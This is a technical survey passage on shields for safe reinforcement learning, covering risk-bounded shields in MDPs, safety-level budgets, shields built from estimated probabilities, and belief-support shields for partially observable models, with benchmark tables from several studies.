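Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a power-management problem. They ran each model with three agents (greedy, cautious and random) and three risk limits, for 36 combinations. One baseline was an additive δ-shield, which limits the difference, rather than the ratio, between an action's risk and the lowest risk. Each cell of the table gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

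| Model, agent and limit | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, cautious, 0.1 | 0.000, 2% | 0.000, 2% | 0.100, 41% | 0.100, 41% |
| Power management, greedy, 0.05 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Smaller drone model, greedy, 0.2 | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Smaller drone model, random, 0.05 | 0.000, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0.000, 72% | 0.000, 72% |

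The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In others it blocked as much as the classical shield, so tuning its parameter did not reliably give a useful middle ground. The optimistic shield was no better than the additive one, and the pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one. The constructed shields were usually the most permissive of those that respected the limit, but the last row shows that they sometimes gain nothing. The offline shield accepts individual histories, which a random agent seldom repeats.

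None of these shields guarantees progress, and the experiments did not measure how often the drones made their deliveries. Every benchmark had a policy with zero risk. If standing still is such a policy, a shield that replaces risky choices with the safest action can stop the agent altogether. The merged model avoids this because its safest action always leads out of the end component.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

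The two-room proof depends on the shield not knowing what the agent would do in the other room. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply that information by having the agent commit to it in advance. They add a number to the state, called the safety level, which is the highest risk the agent may still take from there. Along with each choice of action, the agent chooses a safety level for every possible next state. The shield imposes two conditions:

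- The average of the next levels, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the current level.
- No next level may be lower than the minimal risk β of its state, since the agent could not keep to it.

In the two-room example, the robot starts with a level of 0.5. It may assign level 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which commits it to the stairs on the right, or it may do the reverse. It may also assign 0.5 to both and toss a coin in whichever room it enters. Every policy within the limit corresponds to some division of the budget. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the shield now acts on a policy that also includes a division of the risk.

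The safety proof shows that the agent reaches bad states with probability at most its initial safety level. A bad state requires a level of 1, so a higher probability would raise the expected level above its initial value, but the expected level never rises.

Suppose the robot has to reach G from the lobby with probability at least 0.75, in the merged model where it cannot idle or wait. Its initial budget is 0.25. Crossing uses 0.2, and because it reaches the ramp with probability 0.8, it can arrive there with a level of 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. A jump needs a level of 0.1, so the robot has to push. If the push succeeds, no further risk is possible, so the whole budget passes to the case where it fails:

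| Failed pushes | Safety level on the ramp | Is a jump allowed? | Success from the lobby if the robot jumps now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | no | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0.089 | no | 0.744 |
| 2 | 0.128 | yes | 0.761 |

The robot may jump after two failed pushes because only some of its runs reach that stage. For a deterministic agent, the optimistic and pessimistic shields permit the jump at the same point. The other branches all end at G or D, so they leave no other choices on which the shields' assumptions could differ.

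To apply the second condition, the designer needs an upper bound on the minimal risk. Ordinary value iteration approaches the minimal risk from below, so stopping early could make a state look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use versions that also provide an upper bound. They show that the best policy in the augmented model achieves close to the highest reward of any safe policy, and that the gap shrinks as the bound tightens.

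However, the shield doesn't guarantee progress, because its constraint covers only bad states. Without the merging step, the robot can idle in the lobby forever with its whole budget unused. It leaves only if the reward makes crossing worthwhile.

*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the method to nested requirements. For example, the agent in their experiments had to remain, with probability at least 0.5 or 0.9, in states from which it would stay safe forever with probability at least 0.6. The augmented state records which parts of the specification must hold from that point on, and the required probability for each temporal condition. As before, the agent is safe during and after training, and the method can find the best policy among the safe ones.

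The logic they use also does not guarantee progress. It contains "weak until", which requires one condition to hold until another does but does not require the second ever to hold. "The robot stays out of the pit until it reaches the goal" is therefore true of a robot that stays in the lobby forever. If a separate mechanism rules out such runs, then by the derivation above, requiring the weak condition with probability 0.75 also requires the robot to reach G with probability 0.75.

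### Shields built from learned probabilities

Unlike the almost-sure shield, all these shields need the transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers the case where the designer knows only the transition graph and estimates the probabilities while the agent is learning. Some of its estimators give an interval for each probability. If the estimated chance of crossing the lobby safely is between 0.7 and 0.9, a robust shield uses 0.7 and an optimistic one uses 0.9. With a requirement of 0.75, the robust shield would rule out crossing and the optimistic one would permit it.

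The shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the agent safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within a small margin of the highest. In the main experiments h was 100, θ was 0.05, and the algorithm updated the shield every 1,000 episodes.

This is again a local test, since the shield doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken or for anything beyond h steps. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a risk at every step for 100 steps. When h was 75 or less, the agent took the more rewarding road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. When h was 100 or more, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe. In an air traffic simulation with the default settings, 8.3% of episodes under the final policy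 were unsafe, despite the 5% limit on each decision. The shield relied mostly on its fallback rule there, because the other aircraft's random movements are hard to estimate.

The method does not guarantee that the agent reaches a goal, and a cautious shield can prevent it from doing so. Where data are scarce, the robust shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. The algorithm therefore lets the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps that are exploratory, which makes training somewhat less safe.

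Even so, the agent can get stuck. In one environment, an ant must walk around a predator to reach its goal. In a recorded run of 10,000 episodes with a shield based on single estimates instead of intervals, the ant almost never left the area around its starting point. More frequent updates did not help in that environment, where the average final reward was −10.7 with an update every 250 episodes and 6.2 with one every 1,500. No update frequency was best in all five environments.

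### What changes when the required probability is one

The impossibility does not hold when the limit on risk is zero, because the classical safety shield is then both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues' framework explains why. They prove that if a shield leaves several policies unchanged, it also leaves unchanged any policy that agrees with one of them on each history. For example, such a policy may follow the first in the left room and the second in the right. If none of the original policies ever risks the pit, neither does the combined policy. But when the limit is positive and each original policy takes all the allowed risk on a different branch, the combined policy can exceed the limit.

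By the same result, no progress shield is the most permissive, even at probability one. On every finite history, the policy that waits forever on the ramp agrees with some policy that eventually pushes. A deadline on waiting removes this obstacle, so every policy that uses only allowed actions reaches the goal almost surely. But the trade-off between branches remains no matter how strictly the designer enforces progress.

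A requirement of probability one therefore leaves a largest winning region, and the shield can judge the risk of each action from the transition graph alone, without knowing the agent's history. For a threshold below one, a small error in a transition probability can determine whether any shield can meet the requirement. If crossing the lobby succeeded with probability 0.74 instead of 0.8, the graph would be the same, but no policy could reach G from the lobby with probability 0.75.

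## When the agent cannot observe the full state

All the shields described so far use the agent's current state to decide which actions to allow. A robot cannot determine its exact state if its position sensor is noisy or if it cannot see whether the door in front of it is locked. Its shield must then allow only actions that are acceptable in every state the robot might be in.

The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends an MDP with a function that assigns an observation to each state. The agent sees the observation but not the state, so its policy can depend only on its past actions and observations. The agent's belief is the probability of being in each state given this history, and its belief support is the set of states with positive probability.

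### Why only the possible states matter

Suppose the agent is in state s with probability b(s) and follows a policy π. It reaches the goal with probability

Σₛ b(s) · Prₛ(reach G),

where Prₛ is the probability under π when the agent starts in s. The weights b(s) add up to one, so this sum is one exactly when π reaches the goal with probability one from every state in the support. Changing the weights makes no difference as long as they stay positive. A support is therefore winning if a single policy reaches the goal almost surely from all of its states.

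The agent must follow the same policy in all states it cannot tell apart. Suppose a robot stands on one of two ramps that look alike. On one, the left lane leads to the goal G and the right lane to a pit, and on the other the lanes are swapped. A robot that knew its ramp could surely reach G, but one with only 99% confidence in which ramp it is on cannot reach G almost surely. It could still guarantee reaching G with probability at least 0.99, but unlike an almost-sure guarantee, this threshold guarantee depends on the exact probabilities the robot assigns to the two ramps.

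Any non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy works. But the union of two winning supports can be losing, as the ramps show. The largest winning region in a POMDP is therefore a set of supports, not a set of states.

In a POMDP, unlike in a finite MDP, policies may reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one even if no policy reaches it with probability one. Suppose both ramps are equally likely and the robot can ask for hints before it moves, each correct with probability 0.7. If it waits until one answer leads by six, it picks the right lane with probability 1/(1 + (3/7)⁶), or about 0.994. Waiting for a larger lead brings this probability closer to one. But every finite sequence of hints is possible on either ramp, so the support never shrinks, and an almost-sure shield blocks both lanes however many hints agree. *Revelations* (2024) cites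 a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether policies can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one.

### The graph of belief supports

The agent can track its support using only the transition graph. After action a and observation z, the new support contains every state that produces z and can be reached by taking a in some state of the old support. These updates form a graph whose vertices are the supports. If n states share one observation, they alone give 2ⁿ − 1 supports.

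Junges and colleagues reduce the problem to almost-sure reachability in this graph. They treat each update as a random event with positive probability, count a support as a goal if it contains only goal states, and count it as bad if it contains any bad state. This reduction can make a support seem winning when it is not, as in the hidden lock example. A robot that does not know whether its door is locked has the support {locked, unlocked}. Pushing leads either to the goal or back to the same support, so in the graph it looks like pushing on the ramp, and the support seems to be winning even though no number of pushes will open a locked door.

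The remedy is to track pairs (s, B), where s is the actual state and B is the support. The agent chooses its action from B alone, but every s in B needs its own path to the goal. An exact algorithm starts with all supports that contain no bad state. An action is allowed at a support if all its possible next supports remain in the set. The algorithm repeatedly removes any support containing a state that has no path to the goal through allowed actions. An agent that then picks at random among the allowed actions reaches the goal almost surely, by the usual retry argument. The pairs also work when the agent can reach the goal without noticing, in which case the support may never shrink to goal states alone. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) use pairs of this kind for Büchi objectives in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, and also note that supports alone do not contain enough information.

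With n states there are at most n · 2ⁿ pairs, so the algorithm takes exponential time. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. A winning policy may also need exponentially many memory states.

One easier special case is the multi-environment MDP, in which the agent observes its state but does not know which of several MDPs it is in. The building with hidden locks is an example, since the robot knows where it is but not which doors open. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) shows that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve this case. It helps that the agent never has to reconsider an environment it has ruled out, so the set of possible environments can only shrink.

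### Deadlock-free and productive regions

A set of supports is deadlock-free if each support in it has an action whose possible next supports are all in the set. If no support in the set contains a bad state, a shield can keep the agent safe by keeping the agent's support in the set, but this does not guarantee that the agent can make progress. In the original robot example, where the robot observes its state, the set containing only {R} is deadlock-free because the robot can wait.

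For progress, the set must also be productive, meaning that every member has a path to the goal that never risks leaving the set. Junges and colleagues require each support to be winning and to have such a path, but the hidden lock example shows that these conditions are too weak. Suppose a detour around the door always leads to G, but the set omits it. The support {locked, unlocked} is then winning because of the detour, and pushing provides a path between supports, yet a shield for this set would allow only pushing. Such a path must exist from each state in the support, as it does in the regions that their search method finds.

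With this stronger condition, a shield built on a smaller productive region is still correct. The region need not contain every winning support, because the proof for fair agents requires only that allowed actions never lead out of the region and that a path to the goal always remains.

### A maze that requires memory

Junges and colleagues illustrate their method with a maze of eleven cells. Cells 1 to 5 form a corridor from west to east. Three two-cell passages lead south from it: cells 6 and 9 below cell 1, cells 7 and 10 below cell 3, and cells 8 and 11 below cell 5. The goal is cell 10, and cells 9 and 11 are traps. The robot observes only the directions in which it can move, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike.

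Suppose the robot starts in cell 6 or cell 8 and doesn't know which. It must go north, because south leads to a trap from either cell. A memoryless policy would then also have to go north in cell 7, where only going south leads to the goal. Choosing at random between north and south doesn't help, because the robot might go south at the start. So no memoryless policy wins from {6, 8}.

A robot that tracks its support can win. Going north from {6, 8} takes it to cell 1 or cell 5, which look different, so it then knows where it is. When it later reaches cell 7, its support is {7} and it can safely go south. A shield allows only north at {6, 8} but both directions at {7}. Even {6, 7, 8} is winning, because after one step north the robot knows which passage it was in.

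The search method finds such policies without constructing the graph of supports. It first looks for memoryless policies and finds one that wins from cells 1 and 5. Under this policy, the robot heads towards the middle of the corridor and then goes south. Cells 2 and 4 look alike, so the robot has to choose east or west at random there. From cell 1 it needs six steps on average, compared with four for a robot that remembers where it started.

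The method then adds an action called a shortcut to every cell, which represents following the earlier policy from that point on. In the model, the shortcut leads straight to the goal from any cell where that policy wins and to a trap from any other. A memoryless policy can now win from {6, 8} by going north and taking the shortcut in cell 1 or 5. In the real maze, the robot needs memory only to record that it has switched policies. Shortcuts do not change which supports are winning, but they make winning policies easier to find.

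### Searching with a SAT solver

A SAT solver looks for truth values that satisfy a logical formula. An earlier method by Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies used one to find a memoryless policy from a given starting support. The variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation and which states it may then reach. The formula requires that:

- the policy has at least one action for each observation;
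- no reachable state is bad, and every possible successor of a reachable state is also marked as reachable;
- each reachable state has a rank, and the policy may move from it to a state of lower rank, with rank 0 reserved for the goal.

The designer has to guess the highest rank in advance, and also the amount of memory if no memoryless policy exists. Junges and colleagues avoid both guesses. They use an SMT solver, which also handles numbers, so ranks need no upper limit, and shortcuts supply much of the memory. Each time the solver finds a policy that wins from a new support, the algorithm adds that support to the winning region and searches again. It stores only the largest winning supports, since all their subsets are winning too.

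The region is productive after every round, so the designer can stop early. Even when the solver finds nothing more to add, the region may lack supports whose winning policies need more memory than the shortcuts provide. Adding explicit memory to the model makes the method complete but requires exponentially more computation.

Junges and colleagues compared this search with a standard model checker that stores the graph of supports as decision diagrams. They used twelve grid models from six domains, with a limit of 15 minutes per model. The table shows seven of the models. The first number in brackets is the side length of the grid.

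| Model | States | Belief supports | SAT-based search | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks (4) | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | 400 s |
| Rocks (6) | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | out of time |
| Refuel (6, 8) | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Refuel (7, 7) | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 s | out of memory |
| Avoid (7, 4) | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | out of time |
| Obstacle (6) | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s | 6 s |
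| Obstacle (8) | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s | out of memory |

The SAT-based search finished on all twelve models, while the decision-diagram method finished on three. Junges and colleagues report that the search found the maximal winning regions on their benchmarks, but only those three models allow a direct comparison. The earlier one-shot method was sometimes faster when they hand-picked its settings for each model. With one fixed setting, it solved four of the twelve.

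Stopping the search early saves time but gives a much smaller region. On Obstacle (8), the search found a policy from the starting position in under a second, with a region of 4.5 × 10⁹ supports. After 30 seconds, the region had grown to 3.8 × 10¹⁴. When Junges and colleagues let shielded agents move at random, the larger regions gave the agents visibly more freedom. All shielded runs reached the goal, though only after many steps.

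### Shields for deep reinforcement learning

Carr and colleagues tested these shields in the same six domains with several deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Their main results are for REINFORCE, trained for 5,000 episodes of at most 100 steps. Some agents also received the current belief support as an input, so the researchers could separate the value of this information from that of the shield. In a further test, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually. The table gives the number of episodes in which the agent entered a bad state, averaged over the domains.

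| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Unshielded agents violated the specification in about 63% of training episodes. Knowing the support made learning faster in some domains, but only the shield prevented every violation.

The experiment measured safety and reward systematically, but goal-reaching only incidentally. In the Obstacle domain, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In Evade, where the agent must escape a faster robot, random agents reached the goal in 8% of episodes with a shield and about 1% without. The 8% is consistent with the theorem on fair agents because episodes were limited to 100 steps.

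In the Avoid domain, one unshielded agent learned to be safe without making progress. It stayed in a corner that the patrols could not reach and earned −100 per episode, compared with 991 for the best policy.

### Shields for online planning

A planning agent simulates possible futures before each step instead of learning a policy in advance. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added shields to POMCP, a planner that represents its belief as a set of sampled states called particles. A centralized shield uses one winning region for the whole model, while a factored shield combines regions computed for separate parts, such as the rooms of a building. Either kind can remove forbidden actions only from the agent's next step (prior pruning) or throughout the simulated futures (on-the-fly backtracking).

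The factored method works backwards from the room that contains the goal. In each neighboring room, it treats an exit as a local goal if the exit leads into a region it has already solved. The resulting region can be smaller than the centralized one. In one example, it omits a cell that the centralized region contains, because the robot can escape from that cell only by going back into the previous room and entering again from a better position.

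They ran each planner ten times on nine models. The table gives the average return for four of the models, with the average number of visits to unsafe states in brackets. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000, and each ordinary step has a reward of −1. Both shielded planners use factored shields.

| Model | No shield | Prior pruning | On-the-fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (9) | 974.0 (1.9) | 939.3 (0) | 964.0 (0) |
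| Refuel (9, 6) | 741.9 (40.0) | −259.6 (0) | 760.8 (0) |
| Refuel (12, 8) | −199.0 (192.1) | −248.4 (0) | 933.6 (0) |
| Rocks (9, 6) | 1,008.0 (1.9) | −119.0 (0) | 540.4 (0) |

All four shields prevented unsafe visits wherever they could be computed. Computing the centralized region exceeded the one-hour limit on three of the nine models, including Rocks (9, 6), which has 1.2 million states, while the factored method solved all nine.

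Sheng and colleagues did not report how often the robot reached the goal. The negative returns suggest that it often failed to, even though the shields came from an almost-sure progress specification. They state that an agent satisfies this specification if it stays in a productive region, but they omit the fairness condition. POMCP picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it is not guaranteed to be fair. Prior pruning makes this worse because it estimates these values partly from futures that the shield will later forbid.

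The shield also checks the particles instead of the exact support, so its safety guarantee covers only the states that the particles include. If the robot is in some state with probability 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 particles misses that state about 37% of the time. The shield could then approve an action that is unsafe in that state. Tracking the exact support through the transition graph would avoid this.

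### Larger models and unreliable sensors

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) also divide the model into parts, compute a shield for each, and allow only actions that all the relevant shields accept. On Obstacle (16), this reduced computation time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. The largest Intercept model, with 49,235 states, took 4,601 seconds, while the single-shield method exceeded its 100,000-second limit. They claim to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the largest increase in the state counts they report is about fivefold.

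This study does report goal-reaching, as the share of successful runs.

| Setting | Successful runs during learning | Successful runs after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 90% | 95% |
| Combined shields | 75% | 95% |

Shielded agents therefore reached the goal much more often, but these success rates are for particular learning agents, and the theorem about combined shields covers only the avoidance of bad states. The table's source also lists 3,153 and 1,023 violations for unshielded agents. The earlier study lists the same numbers but used six domains instead of four, so at least part of the comparison may not be new.

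Faster computation cannot solve the problem of unreliable sensors. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tested the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues on four benchmarks. On one, the shield could not be computed because there were too many reachable supports. Another, TaxiNet, had no winning support, so the shield had nothing to enforce. The hint example shows how this can happen. If every reading is possible in every state, the agent can become almost certain of its position without ruling out any state. The alternatives in that study therefore use probabilities. One updates the agent's belief after each reading and compares the risk of an action with a threshold. Others allow for uncertainty about the sensor's error rates.

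Zhou and colleagues use winning supports to plan for temporal-logic objectives, including Büchi objectives, for which no algorithm can decide in general whether a POMDP has a policy with a positive probability of success. Their planner therefore searches for beliefs that give a high probability to a winning support. If the robot is in such a support with probability 0.8 and follows its winning policy, it succeeds with probability at least 0.8. The planner cannot add the probabilities of several winning supports, because each may need a different policy.

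In a small example, their planner found a policy with this certified 0.8. An earlier method, which rewards the agent as if it could observe the state, predicted success with probability 1, but its policy never succeeded. In grid tests, the agent had to visit a goal infinitely often and avoid all traps. The new planner's reported success probability was 0.53 on a 50 × 50 grid, 0.31 on a 100 × 100 grid and 0.06 on a 120 × 120 grid.

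Those figures also depend on how well the planner searches. On the 50 × 50 grid, it returned only 0.33 for visiting the same goal once while avoiding the traps. The true maximum for one visit is at least as high as for infinitely many visits, so the planner must have missed better policies. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the larger automaton for the single-visit objective, which requires a deeper search.
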